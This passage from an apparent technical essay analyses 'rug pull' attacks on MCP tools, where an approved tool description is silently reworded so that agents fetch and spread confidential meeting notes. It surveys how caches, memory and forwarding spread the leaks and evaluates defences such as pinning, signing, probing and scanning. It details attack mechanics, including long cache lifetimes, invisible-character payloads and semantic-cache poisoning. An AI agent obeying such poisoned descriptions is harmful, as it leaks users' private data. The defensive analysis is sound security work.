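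The July revision of MCP makes filtering by field name a little harder. A tool's structured result used to be an object (a set of named fields). Now it can be any JSON value, according to Model Context Protocol. A tool can return a plain list of passages, which has no field names to filter by.

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several ways of finding sensitive data in 1,000 segments of agent traces:

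| Method | Share of leaks found |
| --- | --- |
| Exact matches for markers the researchers had planted | 8.0% |
| The same, plus known formats | 18.0% |
| A language model acting as judge | 92.6% |
| All three together | 93.4% |

Most of what the first two methods missed was paraphrase, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes rather than giving the diagnosis code. The exact shares depend on how many markers and formatted numbers the researchers put into the data, and the paper breaks down only 226 cases by type of leak, though thousands of runs leaked. But the low score for known formats is plausible for office data, where much of what people want to keep private is ordinary prose.

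Format filters also remove things they should keep. The paper's example is a ticket number that looks like a US social security number. A team that sees this happen may loosen its filter, which will then miss even more of the data it should remove.

Exact matching worked much better for Huang and colleagues. They read 200 outputs by hand and found sensitive information in 100 of them, of which exact matching had caught 88. However, their prompts demanded verbatim copies, and they had a complete list of the secrets to look for. The notes tool's passages would also be verbatim copies, so a filter could recognise them if it had the meeting notes for comparison. Few companies would give their logging system a copy of every confidential document, and doing so would create another place the documents could leak from.

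A filter can also be in the wrong place. In *AgentLeak*, a filter on the final answer reduced leaks there from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages between agents and in shared memory stayed at 31% because the filter didn't process them. Similarly, a company that checks only what its assistant tells users would not catch the salary range in the trace.

A stricter filter could keep only the fields that someone has listed as safe. It would drop the new field of passages, but it would not catch extra text in the arguments. The notes tool has always had a parameter for what the summary should contain, so that field would be on the list. If a later description tells the model to include background there, the filter will let text from the user's mailbox into the log.

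## How caches and forwarded messages spread it

A log entry normally stays where it is until someone opens it, but a cache stores a copy for software to reuse and may serve that copy to a different user hours later. People and agents also copy a tool's output into emails, tickets and chat channels.

An agent may use several caches at once. Its long-term memory also brings old material back into new conversations, though it isn't usually called a cache.

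| Store | What it holds | Who can receive it | When it expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-list cache | Tool names, descriptions and schemas | One user, or everyone behind a shared gateway | After a time the server suggests |
| Result cache | Summaries, passages and documents | Anyone whose request matches the cache's key | Typically after minutes or hours |
| Similar-question cache | Finished answers, sometimes an agent's plan | Anyone who asks something close enough | When the operator's settings say so |
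| Model provider's prompt cache | The model's numerical working state | The same organisation, for identical opening text | After minutes or hours |
| Long-term memory | Facts and notes the agent saved | The same user, or a whole team | Often never |

### The July 2026 caching fields

The July 2026 revision of MCP added two fields that a server attaches to some of its responses. The first, ttlMs, is how many milliseconds a client may treat the response as fresh, so 300,000 means five minutes. The second, cacheScope, can be "public" or "private". Any client or shared gateway (a server between many users' clients and their tools) may store a public response and give it to any user. They may reuse a private response only for requests with the same authorisation. Model Context Protocol (2026) based both fields on the header that tells web browsers how long to keep a page.

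According to *Caching*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must include the fields in six kinds of response: a description of the server's capabilities; lists of tools, prompts, resources and resource templates; and the content of a resource, which is a document or other data that a client can read by its address. The tool's description can reach a second user through these fields because it is part of the tool list, but the salary range in a notes tool result cannot, since the six do not include the results of tool calls.

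The server chooses both values, and the client decides whether to honour them. In the official Python kit, a server's responses are private and immediately out of date by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Many developers will change these settings, because repeatedly requesting an unchanged tool list wastes time. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, part of the PHP kit's documentation, makes the tool list public and fresh for an hour.

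### A cached tool list delays the attack and the repair

Suppose a client fetches the notes tool's approved description at 9:00, and the server has marked it fresh for an hour. An attacker takes over the provider's account and changes the description at 9:10. The client keeps using the approved wording until 10:00 and fetches the hostile version at 10:05, when it next needs the tool list.

The attacker sets the hostile version's ttlMs to 24 hours. The provider regains control at noon and restores the original description. The client's cached copy doesn't expire until 10:05 the next morning, so its model continues to read the hostile wording for another 22 hours.

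The cache therefore delays the attack for a time set by the honest provider, then delays the repair for a time set by the attacker. If a provider chooses a very short lifetime so that fixes arrive quickly, a hostile change also arrives quickly, and the short lifetime no longer speeds up fixes once the attacker has chosen a long one.

The Model Context Protocol design proposal for the two fields mentions that a malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime, but rates the risk as minimal because clients may ignore the value or fetch again if they suspect a change. That seems too optimistic for a rug pull. The specification's example of a reason to suspect a change is an unexpected error during a tool call, but a tool that still works after its description changes doesn't produce one.

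A firm limit in the client is more dependable. The Python kit's client caches by default but keeps nothing for more than 24 hours, whatever lifetime the server sets. The specification has no maximum, so other clients could keep a hostile description for much longer.

The provider can also send the list-changed notification, which immediately makes a cached list stale, but only for clients listening when it is sent. An attacker can send it too, to avoid waiting for cached lists to expire at the start of the attack.

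Organisations that run several clients can have them share one cache. With the Python kit, one client may delete the old list after a notification, and another client that missed the notification may then write it back. The Model Context Protocol allows this gap because the 24-hour limit eventually closes it.

Taking the compromised server offline may not help either, because the specification allows clients to keep using an expired tool list if they cannot fetch a new one. Calls to the notes tool would then fail, but its hostile description would remain in the model's context. If that description was written to change how the model uses the team's email tool, it could still do so, since the email tool would still work. The Python kit avoids this by returning an error instead of the expired list.

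A shared gateway can spread the hostile text to people whose clients never contacted the server. If the attacker marks the tool list public, the gateway can fetch it once and give it to everyone in the company. But because everyone gets the same list, the attacker can no longer choose who receives the hostile text.

### When one user's result reaches another

A server can mark a response public by mistake. Suppose the notes server also offers each meeting's notes as a resource, alongside help pages that are the same for everyone, and its developer marks resource contents public with only the help pages in mind. In the TypeScript version of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, that setting applies to every resource on the server, according to FastMCP's *Caching*. The meeting notes would then be public too, and a gateway could give a manager's copy to a contractor.

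According to the specification's security notes, a public response may pass between users with different access tokens (the credentials that identify each caller), even if the server required a login for the original request. Servers must therefore apply their own access controls rather than rely on cacheScope alone. Model Context Protocol describes the field to Python developers as "a label, not a lock". The field must still be set correctly, because the server's access controls cannot protect a copy that the gateway serves without contacting the server.

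The Python kit's client limits the damage by keeping even public entries separate for each user unless the developer turns sharing on. A developer who turns it on trusts the server's labels on behalf of every user of the cache. A hostile operator could deliberately label private documents as public, but would gain little from showing one customer's notes to another, so a mistake seems the more likely cause.

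#### A flaw in a result cache

Some servers also store the results of tool calls, although the official fields do not cover this. When a call matches an earlier one, the server returns the stored result without running the tool again. Whether this is safe depends on the cache's key, which is the details that must match.

In April 2026, the cache key in FastMCP's Python version contained only the method name and the arguments, not the caller's identity, according to FastMCP's *caching*. Aikido (2026), a security company, reported in May that a caller with narrow permissions could receive a result stored from an earlier call by someone with broader permissions, because the permission checks ran inside the code that the cache skipped.

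With the notes tool, a manager could ask for Tuesday's decisions with source passages, and a contractor whose agent then sent the same arguments could receive the salary range. The rewording would have made an existing flaw more serious, because before the description changed, the contractor would have received a three-sentence summary.

Aikido rated the flaw high risk and listed versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.4 as affected. It mattered only on servers that cached responses and gave callers different permissions, and Aikido named no victims in its notice. Version 3.3.0 separates cache entries by access token. According to FastMCP, callers without a token still share one set of entries. This is reasonable for a program on one person's computer but risky for a shared server that leaves login checks to another system. Developers can also undo the protection in the TypeScript version, where a custom cache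 key replaces the whole default key, including the part that separates users.

This mistake has long occurred in web software. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-44457* describes a similar flaw in the web framework Hono, where the cache could give one signed-in user's response to another user.

A result cache can also prolong a rug pull after the repair. A Rust package for building MCP servers keeps tool lists for five minutes and tool results for an hour by default, according to docs.rs' *caching.rs*. If the provider had widened the output by changing only the tool's code, the arguments would be the same before and after the repair, so users could still receive stored passages for up to an hour afterward. If the provider had changed the description instead, calls made under the hostile wording would have included "with source passages" in their arguments. Calls made after the original wording was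 restored would not include that phrase, so they would not match the stored results.

### Caches that match similar questions

People phrase the same question differently, so a cache that matches exact keys misses most repeated questions. A semantic cache therefore compares meanings. It converts each question into a list of numbers called an embedding, measures its similarity to the embeddings of earlier questions, and returns a stored answer if the similarity passes a threshold.

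Suppose a manager asks the company's assistant what the team decided on Tuesday, and the answer quotes the passage with the salary range. A contractor later asks what came out of Tuesday's meeting. If all users share one semantic cache, the contractor may get the manager's answer. The assistant would not call the notes tool, so nothing would check whether the contractor is allowed to read the notes.

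Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, report that providers often share such caches between customers, because more users mean more matches. They argue that false matches are inherent in the design, since a threshold loose enough to match different phrasings also matches some questions that need different answers. They give a lower limit on the share of matches that are wrong:

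wrong matches ≥ 1 − (share of questions the stored answer fits ÷ share of questions that match it)

If a stored answer fits 3 in 100 incoming questions but the cache returns it for 4 in 100, at least a quarter of those matches are wrong. That minimum falls to zero when the cache returns the answer no more often than it fits, so this calculation alone does not prove that a strict cache must make mistakes.

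Their experiments are stronger evidence. They wrote questions whose embeddings landed close to a victim's question, so that the victim received the answer stored for the attacker. This worked 86% of the time without access to the cache's embedding model, and 90.6% of the time in a test on agents. The attack plants bad answers rather than reading private ones, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary users receive a colleague's answer by accident. Their definition of a wrong match also excludes the contractor's case, in which the manager's answer fits the question but the contractor should not receive it.

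Some agents also cache their plans. When a new task matches a stored plan, the agent runs that plan's sequence of tool calls without consulting the model again. A plan made while the notes tool had its second description would include the request for source passages. The agent could therefore keep making that request after the provider restored the first description, until the plan left the cache.

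### Prompt caches

Model providers run a different kind of cache, which is much less likely to spread the notes tool's passages. When an application sends a long prompt that begins exactly like a recent one, the provider can reuse its calculations for the shared part. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache holds the results of these calculations and cryptographic hashes in memory, and keeps no raw text. Entries last at least five minutes, or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews them. Different organisations never share entries.

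OpenAI also caches numerical states instead of text. It keeps them for up to 24 hours and doesn't share them between organisations. Developers cannot clear the cache manually. The model writes a new answer each time, so a cache match never gives a user someone else's finished reply.

A cache can leak a small amount of information within an organisation. Someone could submit guesses at a colleague's prompt and watch for a cache match, which would reveal that somebody had recently sent the same text. This can confirm a good guess at the meeting notes but cannot retrieve them. OpenAI suggests separate cache keys for each customer or user to prevent this leak.

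Prompt caches also do not delay a changed description or its repair. They match exact text, and tool definitions come near the start of the prompt, so any rewording normally makes the provider process the whole prompt again. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* can report "tools_changed" as the reason for a miss. A developer investigating a sudden rise in costs might discover a rug pull this way, although the same reason covers added, removed or reordered tools. The July revision of MCP requires a fixed order for tool lists, which avoids some harmless misses and so makes the remaining ones more informative.

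### Long-term memory

Some agents save notes at the end of a task and load them into later conversations. Such an agent might turn passages from the notes tool into an entry such as "the second designer's salary range is under dispute". Months later, it could use that entry while drafting a job advertisement, when nobody remembers that the information came from a meeting.

Memory is harder to clean up than a cache. A cache usually stores an exact copy with an expiry time, whereas a memory entry may be a paraphrase with no expiry time and no record of which tool supplied it. Searching for the original passage would not find a paraphrase. If a team shares one memory, the entry also reaches colleagues who don't have access to the meeting notes.

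An agent's memory can preserve instructions as well as data. If the agent saves "always request source passages from the notes tool" as a useful habit, restoring the tool's original description will not remove that instruction. How likely the agent is to save it depends on how the product selects what to remember.

### Forwarding

Who can read the meeting notes probably depends on the permissions of the folder that holds them. Once an agent copies a passage somewhere else, the new location's permissions apply to the copy instead.

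Suppose four people can open the notes from Tuesday's meeting. One of them asks the agent to create a ticket for the new designer's equipment, and the agent includes the source passages as background. Everyone with access to the ticket system can now read the salary range in those passages. If the ticket system posts new tickets to a chat channel, the channel's members can read it too, and so may people who join later. An email puts a copy in each recipient's mailbox, where the sender usually cannot delete it. Similarly, removing the postmark-mcp package did not bring back the emails it had copied to its developer.

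Each system in this example applied its own rules correctly, and nobody broke in. The user was allowed to read the notes and to create a ticket. But the ticket system could not apply the folder's rules, because the passage arrived as ordinary text with nothing to show where it came from.

The agent may also forward the passage to a second agent, which may work for a different department with its own tools and logs. The second agent never receives the notes tool's description. If it later sends the passage to an outside supplier, its developers will find nothing wrong with any of their tools.

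The first description happened to limit this kind of spread. A user forwarding a three-sentence summary could read it first and would probably notice a salary figure. Several paragraphs of source passages at the bottom of a ticket are much easier to miss. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents or people forward a tool's output, or whether they forward longer output more often.

### What tool-call traces reveal about a user

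Copies can be sensitive even when they contain no obvious secret. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether someone who sees only an agent's tool calls, and not the conversation, can work out facts about its user. None of the tools in the study was malicious.

The researchers generated 1,000 invented users, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship and religious belief. For each user, an agent carried out one task each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The agents used real tools from 25 MCP servers and made 67,950 calls. A language model then read the calls from each task and guessed all 17 of the user's attributes.

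| What the observer had | Share of attributes guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Only a list of the attributes | 17.97% |
| Tool names, other metadata and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus results | 24.54% |
| The same metadata, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| The complete trace of one task | 26.25% |
| Complete traces of the user's four tasks, linked | 32.77% |

The complete trace of one task improved on guessing by about eight percentage points, a modest gain. Most of the useful evidence was in the arguments. Adding the results made the guesses slightly worse, perhaps because results often include options unrelated to the user, such as hotels they did not choose.

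Exact identities were much harder to recover. The observer got only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right, 34 of them names. It did better on broader attributes, getting citizenship right 57.73% of the time and religious belief 50.03% of the time, although some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses at common values.

With the study's default model, running the attack on all 4,000 traces cost $46.49, or just over a cent each, so an employee with access to old traces could afford to profile every user in a company. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, at 27.78%, but cost more than 20 times as much.

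Duan and colleagues acknowledge that invented users may not behave like real ones. The model that wrote the tasks had access to each user's full profile, so the requests may contain more clues than real people would give. But real traces could also reveal more than these did, since a company may hold months of linked activity for one person, rather than the four tasks here.

The study provides only a baseline for judging rug pulls, because every tool in it kept its original description. A description that makes the model add background to each request would put more text into the arguments, where the observer found the best evidence. Forwarding and shared monitoring systems can also combine traces that separate tool providers would see only in part. It is not known how much either would raise the success rate.

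### How many copies remain after the repair

Suppose a company's agents call the notes tool 200 times a day, and the second description is in use for ten days before the provider restores the first. If every call during that time returns extra source passages, the company ends up with 200 × 10 = 2,000 outputs that contain them.

The company keeps each output in one log for 90 days and in one cache for 24 hours. Users and agents forward 15% of the 2,000 outputs once, which puts 300 copies in tickets, mailboxes and channels with no deletion date.

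| Time after the tool is restored | In the log | In the cache | Forwarded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 30 days | 2,000 | 0 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The cache holds only the last day's outputs when the attack ends, and it is empty a day later. The log starts to shrink on day 80, when the first day's entries are 90 days old, and then loses 200 entries a day. A team that checked after a month would find as many copies as on the first day after the repair.

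Shortening the log's retention to 30 days would clear the log by day 30 but leave the same 300 forwarded copies. To reduce that number, people would have to forward less or delete the copies one by one. If they forwarded 5% of the outputs instead of 15%, 100 copies would remain.

The table assumes that the widened outputs stop as soon as the provider restores the description. If every client had cached the hostile tool list for 24 hours right before then, and the server still returned passages on request, the agents would produce another 200 outputs and forward 30 of them. The company would then have 330 copies with no expiry, and the last log entries would disappear on day 91.

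It also assumes one log and one round of forwarding. A single call can leave four records, so a company that keeps all four might start with 8,000 log entries instead of 2,000, and a recipient can forward a ticket again. The number of copies is a poor guide to the harm, because most of the 2,000 log entries may never be read, while one of the 300 forwarded copies could be a post in a channel that the whole company reads.

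## Detecting the change and asking for approval again

In the previous example, the notes tool's second description was in use for ten days and resulted in 2,000 outputs. A client that kept the approved description and compared it with the new one could have prevented all of them. Storing a fingerprint of the approved definition for this comparison is called pinning. It takes little work and catches any rewording, but someone still has to decide whether the new wording is acceptable.

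### Pinning, step by step

For each tool, the client does the following:

1. When the user approves the tool, the client collects its name, title, description, input schema, output schema and annotations. It adds the server's address or launch command, so that a different server cannot inherit the approval by offering a tool with the same name.
2. The client rewrites this material in a fixed form. A server can send the same data with its fields in another order or with different spacing, which would cause false alarms. A standard called JCS (JSON Canonicalization Scheme) sorts the fields and removes optional spaces, but leaves the wording of the description untouched.
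3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole text. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the description changes the hash completely.
4. It stores the hash and the full text with the user's approval.
5. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it repeats the calculation before the model sees any of the new text.
6. If the hashes match, the client passes the definition to the model. If they differ, it hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it.
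7. It shows the user the old and new text with the differences marked, and asks for approval again. If the user agrees, the new hash replaces the old one.

In symbols, the client accepts a definition only if SHA-256(JCS(new definition)) = SHA-256(JCS(approved definition)).

Blocking calls to a changed tool would not be enough if the model could still read the tool's description, because some of Syed and Yasaei's attacks worked even when the model could not call the poisoned tool.

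The client needs the full text as well as the hash because a hash shows only that something changed. The comparison window should also reveal invisible characters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* is about instructions written in characters that do not appear on screen. Adding these characters to a description changes the hash, but a user comparing the two texts would see no difference and might approve the new one.

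Existing software does only part of this. Vercel, a web-development company, added two functions to its AI development kit, one that fingerprints tools and one that reports later differences. The application must store the fingerprints and decide how to respond, according to the release note, *ai@7.0.19*. *SchemaCaps* reports that the scanner mcp-scan, which came from Invariant Labs and now belongs to the security company Snyk, compared descriptions until version 0.4.5 and then dropped the feature. A design plan for another program, Assay's *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026), would attach a fingerprint to the record of each decision about a tool.

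| Software | What it fingerprints | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vercel's kit, if the developer turns the check on | Title, description, input schema | Output schema, annotations |
| mcp-scan, up to version 0.4.5 | Description | Everything else |
| Assay's planned format | Name, description, input schema, sometimes the server | Title, output schema, annotations |

In the *SchemaCaps* tests, mcp-scan gave no warning when a tool kept its description but gained a parameter for an outside web address. Annotations can also change what a model does, as a false read-only label did in the WebMCP experiments.

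Most developers lack even a partial check. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of 11 agent frameworks, including LangChain and Google's ADK, and tested OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. None of the 12 set-ups compared a tool's description with the version it had received before.

### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the server sent the text the user approved, but that text may itself be unsafe. If the notes tool had asked for source passages from the first day, the client would have stored that wording, and every later comparison would succeed.

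A matching definition also doesn't show that the code is unchanged, so pinning the definition would not have revealed the change in postmark-mcp. If a server runs on the user's own machine, the client can also hash the installed package, but a remote server gives it no package to hash. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends hashing local packages and pinning the host of remote servers until the registry offers something better. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have failed the hash check, but the user would then have had to judge the new release, probably without reading its code.

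### How often the client would ask

*SchemaCaps* counted the approval prompts that real updates would cause. The researchers installed 604 releases of 39 public server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared successive releases in their sample. Pinning complete definitions would have caused 2,004 requests to re-approve existing tools. In 807 of these, only the description or title had changed.

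The number of approval requests depended heavily on the provider. The official reference servers would have caused 109 requests over 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers would have caused 1,895 over 228 updates, or about eight per update. A client could show all the changes from one update in a single window, which would interrupt users less often but give them just as much text to read.

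*SchemaCaps* proposes a rule that requires renewed approval less often. The rule ignores changes to the description and checks whether the new input schema would let the model send something the approved schema ruled out. For example, one of the Desktop Commander server's tools ran commands on the user's computer, and version 0.1.35 added a parameter for choosing which program would interpret them. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have found no problem. But a company that had restricted the commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer rely on those restrictions.

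This rule would have triggered 645 approval requests. It would have flagged 412 of the 580 schema changes that left every old call valid. The researchers judged that at least 76 of those 580 changes gave the model a new or wider choice about something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs. Many of the other requests might therefore have seemed unnecessary, but the researchers did not test this with real users.

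The rule would not have stopped the notes tool's rewording, because the tool's input schema never changed. A client could use the rule for schemas and also ask for approval of every change to a description or title, but it would then have asked at least about 1,450 times. Many of the requests the rule avoids are for the kind of change that a rug pull by description depends on.

### Signed definitions and dishonest signers

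A client can use a pin to detect that a definition has changed, but not to identify who changed it. Under ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, the provider includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs in the definition, then signs it with a private cryptographic key. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, which might come with the application or from a trusted directory.

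The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version number is higher, the client asks the user to approve the new definition. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the client records possible tampering and asks for approval again. If the version is older, the client allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on the client's policy.

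The signature protects against an attacker who can change what the server sends but does not have the key. Such an attacker cannot sign the notes tool's second description, so the client would reject it without asking the user.

A dishonest provider, someone who stole the key, or a new owner who acquired it with the project can sign a harmful description as easily as a harmless one. The client still asks for approval because the text has changed, but an ordinary pin would also have detected that change. The signature might make matters worse if users take "verified" to mean "safe".

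ETDI has two further checks, but neither would stop the notes tool from returning longer passages. The definition can include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses its programming interface supports. A provider can change what the code does without changing the contract, as in the wallpaper example. In another version of ETDI, an identity service issues credentials that list the tool's permissions. But the notes tool already had permission to read the notes, so it would need no new permission to return more of their text.

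A signature also doesn't establish which machine sent a definition, because it would still be valid if another host passed on an exact copy of the signed text. Bhatt and colleagues supply prototype code but no measurements of how well users handle the extra prompts.

### Versions in the registry and in MCP

With pinning alone, each client has a record of only the definitions it has received. If the public registry kept every version of a tool's definition, a user could look up when the notes tool began to offer source passages, and a researcher could search for similar edits across thousands of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends keeping this history, along with a list of differences between versions that clients can read automatically.

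A registry would still depend on the provider to submit the same text that its server sends. A hostile server could also give different descriptions to different clients, as the one in Fogel's report did. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 tools page says that a server's set of tools may depend on the caller's permissions but must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests, a rule that a hostile server can ignore. *SchemaCaps* suggests a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no deletions, so that clients could discover they had received different versions.

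Developers often want version numbers for a different reason, to stop updates from breaking their software. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*, describes an upgrade that first shows up as an error message three steps later in an automated process. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a design for handling outdated definitions, has the model stop and ask the user to reconnect only when old calls no longer work. If a server just adds tools or parameters, the model mentions them at a convenient pause. That is sensible for reliability, but if the notes tool started returning more data, nothing would break, so the model would not stop.

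As of late November 2026, MCP had not adopted pinning, signing or versioning for tool definitions, which have no field for a version or a hash. None of these measures appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, or in the project's index of accepted and final proposals.

MCProspero named two proposals as active in March 2026, SEP-1575 and SEP-1766 ("SEP" is the MCP project's label for a formal proposal). According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that supervises MCP servers, SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. It was still open on 1 May. A published hash would help outsiders compare what they have seen, but a server that changes its description can publish a new hash at the same time, so clients would still have to store the old one.

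The charter of the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group lists changes after approval as a topic for discussion. The group has not yet decided whether to treat them as versioning, grounds for re-approval or security events.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of protection against rug pulls to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls", not a notification that the attacker controls. They are right that such a notification can't be relied on, but the approval window for a call doesn't show that the tool's description has changed. The LangChain team rejected a related report because it expects its library to pass on information exactly as it arrives.

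Operating systems may provide some protection. In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley describes Microsoft's plans for a registry of MCP servers in Windows, which would require signed code and declared privileges and restrict silent changes to tools.

### When the same call has a different effect

A pin compares definitions when the client fetches them, but the server may change after the model writes a call and before the call runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies what happens when it does.

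Kim and Kang's main example is GitHub's MCP server. A model can call it to create a repository, a shared folder for code, by supplying only a name. Version 1.3.0 makes that repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. A model given the newer definition can therefore leave out the privacy setting to get a private repository. If the operator goes back to version 1.3.0 before the call arrives, the same call requests a public one. They confirmed this with unmodified releases, recording the requests without creating any real repositories.

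The change can also happen by chance. When the researchers ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer, every call written for the new version that reached an old copy requested a public repository. Bhatt and colleagues let the client decide whether to accept an older signed definition, and this case is a good reason for the client to refuse it or at least ask the user.

GitHub's definitions differed between the two releases, so a client could have noticed the change by fetching them again just before sending the call. This check would not have caught the change in DBHub, a database server, because the relevant definitions were identical in both releases. The earlier release modified a database despite a read-only setting, and the later one refused the same call.

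Waiting for the user's approval can itself give a server time to change a tool. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its coding agent Codex, the model called an invented tool without naming a recipient, relying on the tool's default. The server changed the default while the call awaited permission. All 12 calls held this way used the new recipient. The model had sent no arguments, so nothing in the call could have alerted the user to the change.

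Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the release the model had read about. The system sends the call to that release for as long as it is available. It can use a newer release only if, when the model wrote the call, an analysis of the source code had already shown that this particular call would stay within its permitted effects. Otherwise, the model has to write a new call. They compared this with simpler policies on six waiting calls, three of which would have become public under the other release:

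| Policy | Safe calls completed | Calls that became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Kang's method | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Only the exact original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Any call to the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six calls are enough to show how the policies differ, but not how often each would matter in practice. The method also requires experts to prepare an analysis for each server. Four such analyses covered 32 releases, three of which needed further review.

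The method depends most on an honest record of which release is running. A company that hosts its own servers can keep that record, but the hostile operator of a remote notes tool could report one release and run another. A simpler precaution is to have the model state important settings explicitly. When the GitHub call specified a private repository, both versions made it private.

### Testing the tool's behaviour

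*ProbeID* compares what a tool does with what it did before. When an organisation first admits a tool, it sends the tool a range of test requests and stores the answers. Later, the client secretly picks some of those requests at random and sends them again. The software removes details that always change, such as timestamps, and scores each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If the average score is too high, the client refuses the tool.

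This would catch a notes tool whose new code adds source passages to every summary. It would miss the attack if the code returned passages only on request, because rerunning the stored tests would repeat the old requests and produce the old summaries. It would probably miss postmark-mcp as well, since a tool can secretly copy an email without changing its answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect theft that leaves the answers unchanged.

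The number of tests needed depends on how much the answers have changed. For a single tool, their bound works out as:

m > (2 ÷ γ²) × ln(2 ÷ δ)

Here m is the number of test requests, γ is the average difference between the old and new answers (beyond any normal variation), and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With δ at 5%, an average difference of 0.5 requires 30 requests, and a difference of 0.1 requires 738. If an attacker completely changes only 1 answer in 100, γ is 0.01 and the bound is nearly 74,000 requests. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same request, checking for exact equality takes far fewer requests. For the same 1-in-100 change, about 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer, provided the attacker's trigger is as common in the tests as in real use.

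The researchers tried both approaches on tools from an agent experiment. The table gives results for 32 random requests per check where the number affects the outcome, using exact equality:

| Situation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Genuine tool offered alongside impostors | Chose correctly in 78.4% of checks and otherwise declined to choose |
| Only an impostor offered | Accepted it in 0.6% of checks |
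| Impostor that differs only on requests outside the test set | Always accepted it |
| Genuine tool offered alone | Always accepted it |

With 64 requests, the exact-equality check rejected every impostor that the tests could distinguish. In a separate trial with a working agent, the checks reduced the number of tasks affected by corrupted tool output from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The share of tasks the agent completed stayed the same, so a user watching only for failures would not have noticed the attack or the improvement.

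The researchers also tested 59 tools from 16 real servers repeatedly over eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed even though the version numbers were fixed, and three of those changes came after the same version was reinstalled. Nothing suggests that these changes were attacks, but they show that a version number is weak evidence that a tool still does the same thing. They would also have caused false alarms. Testing also has practical limits, since a test request to an email tool may send a real email.

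### Writing the description from the code

A client can ignore the provider's wording instead of checking it. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes a new description from a tool's source code. The system first isolates the code that the tool uses, then removes the programmer's comments and shortens long names that could contain misleading claims. A language model writes a description from what remains. Finally, the system runs the tool on sample tasks and deletes any statements that prove false.

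On 208 tasks using 52 tools, agents succeeded 4.3% more often with these descriptions than with the originals. Each description cost about 1.3 US cents and took 26 seconds to produce, so a company could afford a new one for every release.

With this system, a provider could no longer influence the model just by rewording the notes tool's description. But if the code can return source passages, an accurate description might mention that, and the model might still request them and share more than the user wants.

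Attackers can also write the code to mislead the description generator. When Ye and colleagues planted misleading names in the code, the attack's success rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4% over 15 rounds of refinement. They find it reassuring that the rate did not rise steadily, but even the lowest figure is high.

They also trust the source code, on the grounds that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools. The postmark-mcp case is an exception. For most remote servers, the client has no reliable copy of the code to read.

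### Scanning the new wording

A text scanner could help a reviewer decide which changed descriptions to read first. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that checks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and wording that looks like an instruction to use a tool or web address. They tested it on 45 attack scenarios and 125 harmless descriptions from public servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
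| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording like an instruction | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the harmful text was somewhere else, such as in a tool's results. In others, it was phrased as company policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters. Six of the nine false alarms were for descriptions that sensibly told the model to use another tool from the same server.

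The notes tool's offer of "source passages for traceability" would pass all three checks. Even at this false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false if hostile edits are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example. Shaikh and Montaruli call scanning a partial control and recommend combining it with change detection, but they have not yet tested that combination.

Their main experiment shows that an attack's success currently depends heavily on the model. They ran the 45 scenarios on 18 models in each of the 12 set-ups. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the set-ups had almost the same overall rate, between 23% and 26%. "Success" usually meant that the agent had made the attacker's call. In 12.1% of the successful runs, the researchers confirmed that a planted secret had leaked.

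The Pydantic AI framework had a lower rate of 16.6%, mostly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios in which the attacker copied a legitimate tool's name. A rug pull would not trigger this refusal because the tool keeps its own name.

### How the defences compare

A pin would cover a default that is part of the definition, but not one that exists only in the code. The table assumes that each defence works as designed and that the user reads any request for approval.

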